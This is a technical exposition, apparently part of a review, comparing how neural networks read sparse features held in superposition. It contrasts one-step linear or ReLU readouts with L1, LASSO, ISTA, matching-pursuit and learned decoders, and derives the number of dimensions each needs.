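Borobia and colleagues compared real dictionaries with the limit. They collected 40 matrices that others had released for language models from five families, with widths from 576 to 4,096. Twenty-four came from sparse autoencoders. The other 16 came from the MLP blocks of a single model, and each of their columns is the direction along which one neuron writes its output. The matrices had between 4.5 and 85.3 times as many directions as dimensions. Borobia and colleagues scaled every column to length 1 so that differences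 in length would not affect the results.

For each dictionary, they calculated the smallest mean squared interference that any linear readout with unit gain could achieve and divided it by the limit. A ratio of 1 means that some readout reaches the limit. The calculation uses a number called the leverage of each feature,

h_i = a_iᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹a_i,

which is low when many other features lie in similar directions. With the best probe, the squared interference terms on feature i add up to 1/h_i − 1. The leverages always add up to d, so the total is smallest when they are all equal to d/m. The ratio therefore measures only how unevenly a dictionary distributes its features over the available space.

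Seven random dictionaries, matched in shape to the released ones, had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. All 40 released matrices had higher ratios than their matched controls, from 1.0055 to 1.2018. Since random directions come even closer to the limit than trained ones, being close to it is not evidence that training has found an efficient arrangement. The differences are modest. A ratio of 1.0055 corresponds to a noise standard deviation about 0.3% higher, and 1.2018 to one about 10% higher. However, 10% more noise in every reading of the worked example would raise the expected number of errors from 0.27 to about 0.8, even with the best threshold.

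The excess could have come from the way sparse autoencoders are trained. Borobia and colleagues checked this with two sets of autoencoders released by EleutherAI, one trained on the language model SmolLM2-135M and the other on a copy of the model with random weights. Both sets used the same training recipe, data and ten layers. The random-weight set had ratios between 1.0038 and 1.0065, and the trained-model set had a higher ratio in every layer. This is good evidence that fitting an autoencoder does not produce most of the excess by itself and that the trained model's activations matter. But it comes from only one model, and the lowest of the 40 ratios falls within the range of the random-weight set.

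The ratio depended more on the layer than on the size of the dictionary. For Qwen3-8B, it was 1.2018 at layer 17 and 1.0178 at the last layer, though other model families did not follow this pattern. In one layer of Pythia-160m, increasing the number of directions from 5.3 to 85.3 times the number of dimensions raised the ratio only from 1.0674 to 1.0734.

The leverages also give a number of active features at which at least one feature cannot be read correctly on every input by any linear readout with a threshold. The released matrices reached this point at 13 to 45 active features, 4 to 40 fewer than the matched random dictionaries. This guarantee concerns the worst feature on the worst input, so it gives little information about typical errors. The number depends on the same leverages as the ratio, so the agreement between the two is a consistency check and not independent confirmation.

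Borobia and colleagues state other limits. They used only the matrices and no activations, so they could not identify directions that never become active. Such directions change the leverage of all the others without affecting what the autoencoder computes, and the widest dictionaries are the most likely to contain them. They also did not test whether a higher ratio makes a dictionary worse at reconstructing activations or at helping researchers change a model's behaviour. The measurements describe the geometry of the directions but do not establish that these directions are the features the model uses.

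### When features occur together

The ratio gives every pair of features equal weight, although some pairs are often active together and others never are. For a particular distribution of inputs, the average squared interference on feature i is

Σ_{j≠i} Σ_{l≠i} ⟨a_i, a_j⟩⟨a_i, a_l⟩ E[z_j z_l],

where E[z_j z_l] is the average product of the two values. If the directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together, the terms with j ≠ l average out and leave k/d. Training can produce directions that do depend on these co-occurrences, and then the terms need not cancel.

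The simplest case is two features that always occur together and share a single dimension, each with the direction 1/√2. When both are active, x = √2 and each reading is exactly 1, half from the feature itself and half from interference. The gain is 1/2, but this does no harm because the other feature always supplies the rest. If one feature occurs alone, both readings are 1/2.

Prieto and colleagues generalize this example. If the feature values are so correlated that they vary along at most d independent directions, a linear readout can reproduce them all exactly. With values measured from their averages, the interference on feature i is then (1 − ‖a_i‖²)z_i, the part of the signal that the feature's own direction does not supply. This is consistent with the impossibility of exact linear readout in general, because that result depends on feature vectors that such data never contain, such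 as one with a single active feature.

A linear decoder recovers the two features that always occur together, so they are in linear superposition. The rare independent pair with opposite directions is in non-linear superposition because recovering it requires a ReLU. Prieto and colleagues found both kinds in their word-list networks, which they trained on the 10,000 most frequent words in a Wikipedia corpus, excluding common function words. A linear decoder explained 98% of the variance in the twelve months, although none of their directions was at right angles to all the others. With 50% of the variance as the criterion, a network with 800 dimensions had the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition and 4,073 others in non-linear superposition.

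How well the network reconstructs a word can depend heavily on context. When "Beatles" was the only active word, the network hardly reconstructed it, but in real passages its output explained more than half of the word's variance. Interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles". When related words appeared without it, a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal. The negative bias also makes some words hard to detect in unusual contexts. For example, "Christmas" gave an output of only about 0.2 when it occurred alone.

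The estimate √(k/d) can therefore be too high or too low for a trained network. Correlated features can support one another's readings, making them more accurate than estimated. But if 20 active features each overlap with an absent one by 0.032, all with the same sign, the absent feature's reading is 0.63 instead of a typical 0.14. With random directions, this would be about 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, but it could happen regularly in passages on a related topic. The number of false positives would then depend on the subject of the text as well as on k, d and m.

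It is unclear how often this happens in large language models. The word lists Prieto and colleagues used are much simpler than natural text, and most of their networks use each feature's own direction as its probe. Prieto and colleagues also don't have a complete mathematical account of when a network uses correlations and when it filters out interference.

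## Decoding by optimization

When m exceeds d, infinitely many feature vectors reproduce x exactly, so an optimization-based decoder needs a rule for choosing one of them.

### L1 decoding

L1 decoding solves the problem

minimize |z′_1| + … + |z′_m| subject to Az′ = x.

The constraint admits only candidates that account for all of x. Mathematicians call the sum of absolute values the L1 norm.

If three features have directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and only feature 2 is active, with value 1, then x = (0.6, 0.8). The candidates are (0.6t, 1 − t, 0.8t) for every number t. Their L1 norm is 1 at t = 0 and larger everywhere else, so the decoder returns the correct answer, (0, 1, 0). Minimizing the sum of squares instead would give (0.3, 0.5, 0.4), which makes all three features appear active.

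The difference arises because replacing one value of 1 with two values of 0.5 halves the sum of squares but leaves the sum of absolute values unchanged. Minimizing the L1 norm therefore favors spreading the signal over several features only if their directions reproduce x with less total strength. Here features 1 and 3 need a total strength of 1.4 to replace feature 2 at strength 1. If all directions have length 1 and no two are parallel, L1 decoding always recovers a single active feature, by the triangle inequality.

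The L1 problem is a linear program, which standard methods solve efficiently, unlike the search for the sparsest candidate. It always has a solution with at most d nonzero values, however large m is. That solution may not be the right one, so the method also needs a condition on A.

### When the answer is exact

Any two candidates differ by a vector h in the null space of A, meaning that Ah = 0. *Thresholded Basis Pursuit* (Saligrama and Zhao, 2008) rewrites the L1 problem as a search over this null space. L1 decoding recovers every k-sparse z exactly if and only if A has the null-space property: for every nonzero h in the null space and every set of k features, the absolute values of h on those k features add up to less than those on all the other features.

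To see why this is enough, let S be the set of active features. Adding h to the true z can lower the L1 norm on S by at most the total size of h there. Outside S the true values are zero, so adding h raises the norm by the full size of h on those features. If this increase is always larger than the greatest possible decrease on S, every other candidate has a larger norm than z. The condition is also necessary. If some h has at least half of its total size on k features, the vector containing only those k entries produces the same activations as the vector containing the negatives of the remaining entries, and the k-sparse vector's L1 norm is at least as large as the other's.

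Checking the null-space property directly is impractical for a large dictionary. A better-known sufficient condition is the restricted isometry property, under which A changes the squared length of every 2k-sparse vector by at most a small fraction δ, so any 2k feature directions behave almost like perpendicular unit vectors. This condition is stronger than the linear independence that makes a k-sparse answer unique, and it also keeps different sparse answers distinguishable when there is a little noise. Random dictionaries have the property with high probability once d is a large enough multiple of k log(m/k).

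Noise in x creates another difficulty, because an exact constraint forces the decoder to explain the noise as well. A common remedy, known as LASSO, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimize ½‖x − Az′‖² + λ‖z′‖₁.

A larger λ gives a sparser answer but pulls the values of active features further towards zero. Saligrama and Zhao instead keep the exact constraint, solving the L1 problem as if there were no noise. They then discard every value smaller than half the weakest strength an active feature can have, and refit the rest by least squares. For binary features, this cutoff is 1/2, the same as a one-step readout might use, but they apply it after fitting all the features to x jointly. Saligrama and Zhao prove that this method recovers the active features and their signs under suitable conditions on the noise, and point out that it does not require tuning λ to the noise level.

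### Iterative soft thresholding and matching pursuit

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) solves the LASSO problem by repeated correction:

1. Start with the estimate ẑ = 0.
2. Compute the residual x − Aẑ, which is the part of x that the estimate leaves unexplained.
3. Take the inner product of the residual with each feature direction, divide by a constant L, and add the result to that feature's estimate.
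4. Move every value towards zero by λ/L, stopping at zero. This operation is called soft thresholding.
5. Return to the second step until the estimate stops changing.

The constant L must be at least the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, which prevents the corrections from overshooting. If features cannot be negative, soft thresholding becomes a subtraction followed by a ReLU, and one pass is

ẑ ← ReLU(ẑ + Aᵀ(x − Aẑ)/L − λ/L).

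On the first pass ẑ is zero, so the result is ReLU(Aᵀx/L − λ/L). This is a one-step readout with probes a_i/L and a bias of −λ/L. From the second pass on, the term AᵀAẑ subtracts the interference expected from the features found so far.

The first pass is rarely the best one-step readout. The eigenvalues of AᵀA add up to m, and at most d of them are nonzero, so the largest is at least m/d. With 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 features, L is at least 100, so the first pass returns active features at about 1% of their strength or less. Later passes can strengthen them, but a one-step network would need larger weights.

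Orthogonal matching pursuit selects features one at a time:

1. Start with no selected features and a residual equal to x.
2. Select the feature whose direction has the largest inner product, in absolute value, with the residual.
3. Find the values of all selected features that reproduce x as closely as possible, by least squares.
4. Subtract the reconstruction from x to get the new residual.
5. Return to the second step until there are k selected features or the residual is small enough.

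Refitting all the selected features in each round corrects earlier estimates that included interference. A wrongly selected feature stays in the set, but a later refit may give it a value near zero.

### Three directions in a plane

Three unit vectors 120 degrees apart are enough to show how these decoders differ. The ReLU readout in the table uses each feature's own direction as its probe and has no bias.

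| True values | ReLU readout | L1 decoding | Non-negative L1 decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (1, 0.2, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, −0.2) | (1, 0.2, 0) |

Because the three directions add up to zero, the null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1). Every candidate is therefore the true vector with the same number added to all three entries. L1 decoding subtracts the median of the three true values from each, and non-negative L1 decoding subtracts the smallest. The ReLU readout subtracts the average, multiplies by 1.5 and sets negative results to zero.

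With one active feature, all three methods are exact. With two equally strong features, the readout identifies both but at half strength, because each lowers the other's reading by 0.5. Unrestricted L1 decoding does worse because a_1 + a_2 equals −a_3, so a single feature with value −1 reproduces x with half the L1 norm of the true solution. The null-space property holds for k = 1, since one entry of (1, 1, 1) is smaller than the other two combined, but fails for k = 2. Requiring non-negative values excludes the incorrect solution.

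When the second feature has strength 0.2, its reading is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The readout misses any second feature less than half as strong as the first. A bias above 0.3 would make this reading positive, but it would also make the second feature seem active when only the first is present at strength 0.5. Non-negative L1 decoding recovers the strengths of both features.

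ISTA reaches the same answer gradually. With L = 1.5, a negligible λ and non-negative values, its first four estimates are (0.6, 0, 0), (0.8, 0, 0), (0.87, 0.07, 0) and (0.91, 0.11, 0). The weak feature appears only on the third pass, once the estimate accounts for enough of feature 1. After that, each pass reduces the remaining error by a third.

Matching pursuit selects feature 1 first and gives it the value 0.9. The residual then has an inner product of 0.15 with a_2 and −0.15 with a_3. A version that accepts only positive values selects feature 2 and recovers (1, 0.2, 0) exactly. In the unrestricted version, features 2 and 3 are tied, and if it selects feature 3, it returns the same (0.8, 0, −0.2) as L1 decoding.

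### The argument for one-step reading

In the passage on linear accessibility that Garg and colleagues quote, Elhage and colleagues add that a network could not select a non-linearly represented feature "in a single step". One can expand this into an argument that networks do not use optimization-based decoding:

1. A layer applies one affine map, meaning a linear map plus a bias, and then a simple nonlinearity.
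2. L1 decoding takes many steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before.
3. The next layer has to use the features as soon as it receives the activations.
4. Networks therefore read features in one step.

The description of a layer is accurate for simple networks but leaves out part of a transformer, the architecture of most language models. Between attention operations, which move information between positions in the text, a transformer has MLP blocks that add their output to their input:

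x + W_out ReLU(W_in x + b).

If the rows of W_in are feature directions and W_out is −A, with suitable scaling, the block subtracts a first readout's reconstruction of x from x and passes the residual to the next block. An ordinary block could therefore perform one correction, but it would need a hidden neuron for every feature it corrects, and the network would have to store the first estimates somewhere else.

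L1 decoding takes many steps when it must find the exact answer for any input, but a network may need only a good approximation on the inputs it usually receives.

The third premise is too strong. Each block in a transformer adds to a running vector, so later blocks can use information from earlier ones. A network could therefore improve its estimate of a feature over several layers before using it. It would still have to read in one step any feature that the next layer needs, and the layers used for decoding would have less capacity for other computation.

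### Learned and recurrent decoders

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, tested how much a few steps can achieve. They turned each iteration of ISTA into a network layer, a technique now called unrolling. Their network, LISTA, starts with a one-step readout, ẑ = h(Wx), where h is soft thresholding, and then applies corrections of the form ẑ ← h(Wx + Sẑ). In ISTA, the dictionary determines the matrices W and S, but LISTA learns them, along with the thresholds, from inputs paired with their LASSO solutions.

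The inputs were image patches of 10 by 10 pixels, and the dictionaries had 100 or 400 directions. The table gives the squared distance from the LASSO solution. FISTA is a faster version of ISTA that uses momentum.

| Decoder | Error with 100 directions | Error with 400 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained one-step readout | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| LISTA, 1 correction | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| LISTA, 3 corrections | 0.98 | 2.12 |
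| LISTA, 7 corrections | 0.52 | 1.62 |
| FISTA, 1 iteration | 21 | 22 |

A single correction removed about half of the readout's error. FISTA needed 18 iterations to match it with 100 directions and 35 with 400. The trained readout was also far better than one iteration of FISTA, so how one-step readout compares with optimization depends on whether training can adapt the weights.

Gregor and LeCun explain the benefit of the correction using two filters that respond to edges at similar angles. When an image contains only one of the edges, a one-step readout activates both filters. The matrix S lets the better-matching filter suppress the other, an effect known as explaining away. In one test, removing about 80% of the connections in S raised the error only from about 1.6 to about 2.0. *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019), a review of this technique, reports later proofs that LISTA's error can fall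 by a constant factor with each layer.

These results show that useful sparse decoding does not require dozens of steps, but they leave open whether a typical network layer could do the same, because LISTA keeps a separate value for every feature. With 400 directions in 100 dimensions, each of its layers has 400 units. A network with fewer neurons than features could not hold the estimates separately between steps.

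LISTA is also trained on correct feature values, which an ordinary language model never receives. *Learned Greedy Method (LGM)* (2020) notes that preparing these training examples requires knowing the dictionary in advance, although an alternative version of LISTA learns by reconstructing its input instead. Gregor and LeCun note that LISTA is designed only to give good approximations on inputs like those in its training data, and that it may not converge if run for more steps than in training.

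A better decoder may not help much with the task that follows. Gregor and LeCun trained classifiers of handwritten digits on values from a related network that unrolls coordinate descent, a method that updates one feature at a time. On whole images, the test error was 2.65% with a one-step readout, 2.32% after ten corrections and 2.15% with exact decoding. The benefit of exact decoding was clear but modest in this test, where the dictionary had as many directions as the images had pixels. It could be larger when features outnumber dimensions.

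Recurrent circuits can reuse the same units for each correction, so they do not need a separate layer for each one. Gregor and LeCun cite a 2008 circuit by Rozell and colleagues as a continuous-time form of ISTA that is relevant to biology. In this circuit, each feature has a unit whose internal value moves towards ⟨a_i, x⟩ minus the interference predicted from the other units' outputs. Applying a threshold to this value gives the unit's output.

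In the example with z = (1, 0.2, 0), the internal value of unit 2 first moves towards −0.3. Because a_1 and a_2 have an inner product of −0.5, this target rises as the output of unit 1 grows. The target becomes positive once that output exceeds 0.6, and with a negligible threshold the circuit settles at the correct values. Simple neurons can therefore perform optimization-based decoding if they have time to settle. One forward pass through a transformer doesn't allow this, since it has a fixed number of layers, usually with different weights.

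### Transformers built from sparse-coding steps

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, designed a transformer, CRATE, whose layers are supposed to carry out an optimization. It represents an image as a set of vectors, one for each patch. In each layer, an attention operation draws these vectors towards a few low-dimensional subspaces, and an ISTA step then makes them sparser. The ISTA step replaces the usual MLP block and has the form

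ReLU(y + ηDᵀ(y − Dy) − ηλ),

where y is a patch's vector after attention, D is a dictionary that the layer learns, and η is the step size.

This is weaker evidence against the one-step argument than it appears, because the dictionary in this design is d × d and so does not represent more features than dimensions. The derivation also assumes that the dictionary's columns are nearly perpendicular. If they are exactly perpendicular unit vectors, DᵀD is the identity and the expression becomes ReLU((1 − η)y + ηDᵀy − ηλ). With η = 1 this is an ordinary one-step readout, and there is no interference for further steps to remove. The decoding problem also differs from layer to layer, because each layer has its own dictionary and attention changes the vectors in between.

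Yu and colleagues found that the vectors in a CRATE model trained on ImageNet became sparser and more compressed in most layers, and that training strengthened this effect. A CRATE model with 22.8 million parameters classified 70.8% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 72.4% for a standard vision transformer of nearly the same size. A standard model with 5.7 million parameters reached 71.5%. CRATE therefore works on real images but uses its parameters less efficiently than a standard transformer on this task.

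In a longer paper, *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction: Compression Is All There Is?* (2023), removing the ISTA step lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.8% to 61.9%. In a language model of this design, removing the step raised the prediction loss from 3.37 to 3.68. The step is clearly useful, but removing it also removed the layer's ReLU and the weights of D, so these results don't show whether sparse coding helps more than some other block in the same place would.

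Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, tested whether CRATE performs the optimization it was designed for. The attention operation approximates a gradient step that should compress the vectors, but the approximation omits the gradient term that is largest when inputs are small. In a test with 12 attention-only layers, every layer made the vectors less compressed. In complete models with random initial weights, an overall measure of the objective improved through roughly the first nine layers, perhaps partly because of the ReLU. As training went on, the measure got worse in almost every layer.

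This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found that training helped. But Yu and colleagues measured sparsity and compression separately on ImageNet, while Hu and colleagues used smaller image datasets and combined the two measures with a third term that rewards variety among the vectors. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book that presents CRATE, still reports that each layer reduces the compression and sparsity measures. Nevertheless, Hu and colleagues' results show that deriving a layer from an optimization method does not establish what the layer does after training.

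### What ordinary networks are known to do

Standard transformers only partly resemble CRATE. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) compares the ISTA step to the MLP block of a vision transformer but notes that the skip connection is in a different place. A standard block adds its input after the nonlinearity and the second linear map, whereas CRATE adds it inside the ReLU. Standard training also doesn't require a block's weights to be derived from a dictionary.

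*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) argues that compressed sensing can explain why sparse coding recovers interpretable features from a network's activations. It describes an experiment by Faruqui and colleagues in which people had to find the word that did not belong in a group. Participants were right 71% of the time when the groups came from sparse codes of word embeddings, and 57% when they came from the original embeddings. Because the researchers computed these codes after training, the result supports the idea that the embeddings contain interpretable features, but not that any network decodes them by optimization.

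Evidence that an ordinary model decodes iteratively would have to come from its internal computation. If the model corrects for interference, a later layer's reading of a weak feature should be less sensitive to strong features with overlapping directions, and disabling the neurons that make the correction should bring the interference back. Neurons that respond to a direction and then subtract it from the activations would be consistent with iterative decoding, but they could also be deleting information that later layers no longer use. The interference test would therefore still be necessary after finding such neurons.

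## How many dimensions each decoder needs

If a decoder has to work on every k-sparse input, the number of dimensions it needs is roughly proportional to k for L1 decoding and to k² for a one-step readout. If the decoder may fail on a small share of inputs, the number is roughly proportional to k for both. The one-step readout then needs at most about four times as many dimensions as the LASSO, if all active features are equally strong.

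### Guarantees that cover every input

Garg and colleagues start from the classical theorem of compressed sensing. It states that, for some dictionary with d of order k log(m/k), L1 decoding returns z exactly for every k-sparse z. "Of order" means up to a constant factor. Vompa cites a matching lower bound for decoders that stay accurate when x contains noise. (Without noise or limits on computing time, 2k dimensions can be enough.)

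For linear readout, Garg and colleagues require every reading to be within ε of the true value for every k-sparse z with entries between −1 and 1. They prove that order k² log m dimensions are enough and that order (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary, with constants that depend on ε. The two bounds differ by a factor of roughly log k.

With either decoder, the number of features m can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions d as long as the number of features active at once, k, stays fixed. For a given m, L1 decoding works for k up to a limit roughly proportional to d, while the limit for linear readout is roughly proportional to √d.

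### Why order k² dimensions are enough

The construction uses each feature's unit-length direction as the probe for that feature. If all overlaps between different features' directions are smaller than ε/k in absolute value, the interference from k active features stays below ε.

Random signs provide such directions. Let each of the d entries of every direction be 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability. Each direction then has length exactly 1, and the inner product of two directions is the average of d random signs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, limits the probability that this inner product exceeds μ in size to 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair exceeds μ is below m² exp(−dμ²/2). At d = (4/μ²) ln m this expression equals 1, so at least one choice of signs works for all pairs. Setting μ = ε/k gives

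d = 4k² ln m / ε².

The number of dimensions grows as k² because the overlaps must shrink in proportion to 1/k, while random overlaps shrink only as 1/√d. With 100,000 features and a tolerance of 1/2, the formula gives about 4,600 dimensions for k = 5. For k = 20 it gives about 73,700, not far below the 100,000 that would give each feature its own neuron.

### Why roughly k² dimensions are necessary

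Linear accessibility allows feature directions to overlap heavily, so a proof that some of them must overlap would not be enough. Garg and colleagues instead work with the matrix M = BᵀA, which has rank at most d and whose row i lists how the probe for feature i responds to each feature. If all readings are within ε, the diagonal entries of M exceed 1 − ε. Call an off-diagonal entry large if its size exceeds ε/k. The proof then shows that a small d leads to a contradiction:

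1. No row of M can contain 2k large entries. If row i did, at least k of them would have the same sign. Activating those k features, with feature i inactive, would give a reading larger than ε in size, although the correct value is 0.
2. A theorem by Noga Alon limits how low the rank of a nearly diagonal matrix can be. If an n by n matrix has ones on the diagonal and all other entries are smaller than η in size, its rank is at least a constant times log n / (η² log(1/η)), provided that η lies between 1/√n and 1/2. Dividing each row of M by its diagonal entry puts M in this form, with η close to ε/k. If d is too small, M must therefore contain a large entry.
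3. A single large entry is harmless, so Garg and colleagues apply Alon's theorem to every set of r = m/(4k + 1) features. The rows and columns of M that belong to such a set form a smaller matrix, whose rank is still at most d. If d is below a constant times (k²/log k) log r, every set of r features contains a pair with a large entry between them.
4. Now draw a graph with one point per feature, and connect two points if either feature has a large entry in the other's row. Any r points include a connected pair. Turán's theorem gives the smallest number of connections that such a graph can have, which is at least m²/(2r) − m/2.
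5. Each connection stands for at least one large entry. The m rows therefore contain at least m/(2r) − 1/2 large entries on average, and for the chosen r this equals 2k. Some row has at least 2k large entries, which is impossible.

Turán's theorem lets us move from a statement about isolated pairs to one about a single overloaded probe. The graph with the fewest connections divides the points into r − 1 groups of nearly equal size and connects all points within each group. Each feature is then connected to about 4k others. A connection may come from a large entry in only one of the two rows, so the average row is guaranteed only half that many large entries, or about 2k.

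The theorem requires ε to be above √5 · k^{3/2}/√m. Garg and colleagues consider this a minor restriction because they are mainly interested in k of order log m, but it matters at moderate sizes. With 100,000 features, ε must exceed 0.22 for k = 10 and 0.63 for k = 20, so the theorem does not cover a tolerance of 1/2 at k = 20.

### A threshold does not avoid the bound

Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for the easier task of detecting binary features with a threshold. Suppose that each feature has a probe and a threshold t_i such that, for every k-sparse binary z, the reading exceeds t_i exactly when the feature is active. Then, for k below √m, d must be at least of order

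(k²/log k) log(m/k).

(The sentence that introduces this theorem in the paper omits the division by log k, but the proof supports only the formula above.)

The proof starts by scaling every probe to a gain of 1. Feature i's reading is 0 when no features are active and 1 when only feature i is active, so the threshold t_i must be at least 0 and less than 1. Alon's and Turán's theorems then provide a probe with 2k interference terms whose magnitudes exceed a chosen cutoff, and k of these terms have the same sign. Garg and colleagues use a cutoff of 1/k and write out only the positive case. A cutoff of 1/(k − 1) covers both signs and changes only the constant. If the k terms are positive, activating their features without feature i raises feature i's reading above 1, which produces a false positive. If they are negative, activating feature i with k − 1 of their features lowers its reading below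 0, so the readout misses feature i.

Alon's theorem applies here only if 4k³ is below about m, which is stricter than the stated condition k < √m. The trace limit on average interference fills this gap and also gives a bound without an unknown constant. With gains of 1, the squared interference terms in some row of M add up to at least m/d − 1. Let P be the highest reading that k other features can cause while feature i is inactive, and let N be the most that k − 1 other features can subtract while it is active. A working threshold requires P + N < 1. The k − 1 largest terms in the row therefore add up to less than 1 in size, and every remaining term is below 1/(k − 1). Adding up the squares gives

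d > m / (2 + (m − k)/(k − 1)²).

For m much larger than k², this is about (k − 1)². It lacks the theorem's factor of log(m/k)/log k, but that factor is nearly constant in the range that Alon's theorem does not cover, so the theorem holds there too.

The lower bound still applies if the readout adds a bias and an activation function that never decreases. If the output is positive exactly when the feature is active, then every input with the feature has a higher linear reading than every input without it, so some threshold on the linear reading would work as well. This argument covers the readout ReLU(Wx + b) but not two-layer decoders, which Garg and colleagues leave for future work.

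### When interference partly cancels

If the active features are unrelated to the directions, interference rarely adds up as it does in these proofs, and each reading has noise of about √(k/d), as estimated earlier. The largest of n normal variables is usually about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. With binary features, the highest reading among the inactive features is therefore about √(k/d) · √(2 ln(m − k)), and the lowest among the active ones is about 1 − √(k/d) · √(2 ln k). A threshold fits between them if

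d > 2k(√ln(m − k) + √ln k)².

Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal proved in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (2009) that thresholding succeeds under this condition when the active features are equally strong and there is little other noise. They restated the theorem in *Ranked Sparse Signal Support Detection* (2011). For a fixed set of active features, with the dictionary's directions drawn from a normal distribution, the probability of identifying exactly the right features approaches 1 as m and k grow. The result also describes random inputs, because if thresholding fails on 1% of dictionaries for each active set, then on average a dictionary fails on 1% of active sets.

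For the example of 100,000 features with 20 active, the formula gives about 1,050 dimensions. The best threshold in this calculation is 0.66, close to the 0.67 found earlier by counting expected errors.

The corresponding number for the LASSO is 2k ln(m − k) + k + 1, or about 482 in the example. Wainwright (2009), in *Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery*, proved that this threshold is sharp for random normal directions. The probability of recovering the right features and signs approaches 1 with slightly more dimensions and a suitable penalty, but approaches 0 with slightly fewer dimensions, whatever the penalty. In Wainwright's simulations, with 200 trials per setting, the success curves for three problem sizes coincided once he divided the number of dimensions by 2k ln(m − k).

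The formula follows from a condition for the noiseless case that Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, gives in an earlier version of the paper. Let A_S contain the directions of the active features and let s be the list of their signs. The LASSO leaves an inactive feature at zero if its direction has an inner product of at most 1, in absolute value, with the vector

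w = A_S(A_SᵀA_S)⁻¹s.

For random directions, this inner product is approximately normal with variance k/(d − k − 1). The largest of the m − k values is then about √(2k ln(m − k)/(d − k − 1)), and requiring it to be below 1 gives Wainwright's threshold.

Thresholding needs more dimensions because it has to fit the noise on both active and inactive features into the gap between 0 and 1. The LASSO fits the active features jointly, so only the inactive ones limit it. The ratio of the leading terms is

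(1 + √(ln k / ln(m − k)))²,

which is at most 4 when no more than half of the features are active. In the example it is about 2.3.

Orthogonal matching pursuit needs about as many dimensions as the LASSO. Fletcher and Rangan (2011), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, showed that 2k ln(m − k) dimensions are enough when noise is negligible, which improves on the 4k ln m in an earlier result by Tropp and Gilbert. If k is known only to lie between k_min and k_max, 2k_max ln(m − k_min) dimensions are enough.

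These results do not require every feature to involve every neuron. Omidiran and Wainwright (2008) found the same threshold for the LASSO in *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* when they set most entries of the dictionary to zero at random. The share of nonzero entries can shrink slowly as the problem grows, as long as the number of neurons per feature keeps increasing.

Noise from sources other than interference reduces the advantage of a better decoder. SNR is the ratio of the energy of Az to the energy of this noise. In the 2011 paper by Fletcher and colleagues, the condition for thresholding requires (1 + SNR)/SNR times as many dimensions as it does without noise, because each reading contains both the noise and the interference. For equally strong features, any decoder, however slow, needs at least about 2k ln(m − k)/SNR + k dimensions. When signal and noise have equal energy,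 these formulas give about 2,100 dimensions for thresholding in the example and a minimum of about 480 for any decoder. As the noise vanishes, an exhaustive search needs only slightly more than k dimensions for a typical input, while all three practical methods still need on the order of k log m.

Simulations in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal, 2008), a preprint of the 2009 paper, support a slightly looser condition that replaces 2k(√ln(m − k) + √ln k)² with 8k ln(m − k). The simulations used 100 features, up to 20 of them active, and 1,000 trials per setting. The success rate fell below about 99.5% close to the predicted number of dimensions. The method selected the k features with the largest readings, so it required k but not a threshold.

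### Unequal strengths

The limit of four depends on equal strengths. With negligible noise from other sources, strong active features determine how noisy every reading is, and the weakest active feature still has to stand out from that noise. The interference has a standard deviation of √(Σz_i²/d), so the condition becomes

d > 2(Σz_i² / z_min²)(√ln(m − k) + √ln k)²,

where z_min is the strength of the weakest active feature. Fletcher and colleagues write the same condition using the minimum-to-average ratio (MAR), which is z_min² divided by the average of the squared strengths. The number of dimensions for thresholding is inversely proportional to this ratio. The thresholds for the LASSO and matching pursuit do not depend on it, although noise must be small compared with the weakest feature.

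Suppose 19 of the 20 active features have strength 1 and the last has strength 0.2. The ratio is then 0.042, and the condition for thresholding requires about 25,000 dimensions instead of 1,050, while the LASSO still needs 482. The condition overstates the difficulty somewhat because it treats all 20 features as being as weak as the weakest. If only the weak feature has to stand out from the inactive ones, about 11,000 dimensions are enough to identify it roughly half the time. That is still more than 20 times as many as the LASSO needs.

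In the abstract of their 2009 paper, Fletcher and colleagues accordingly describe detecting relatively weak features as the main benefit of the LASSO and matching pursuit when noise is low. Binary features, which much of the theory of superposition assumes, are therefore an especially favourable case for one-step readout.

A decoder can remove this disadvantage with a single ordered pass. Fletcher and colleagues (2011) analyse a method that is given the order of the features' strengths in advance. It tests each feature once, from strongest to weakest, and subtracts the contribution of each feature it detects before testing the next. When noise is negligible, about 8k ln(m − k) dimensions are enough however unequal the strengths are, and about 9k are enough with the most favourable spread of strengths. Unequal strengths can therefore help this method even though they make thresholding harder,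 because it removes strong features before it tests weak ones.

### Explicit failure probabilities

The formulas for typical inputs describe a limit in which m and k become very large. At 1,050 dimensions, thresholding in the example still makes about 0.2 errors per input on average. Vompa gives a bound for linear accessibility that holds at finite sizes and includes the failure probability δ. For a fixed active set and random unit directions, if x contains no other noise and

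d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ),

then every reading is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The active features can have any values between −1 and 1 that do not depend on the directions. In the example, a tolerance of 1/2 and a failure probability of 1% require about 2,690 dimensions.

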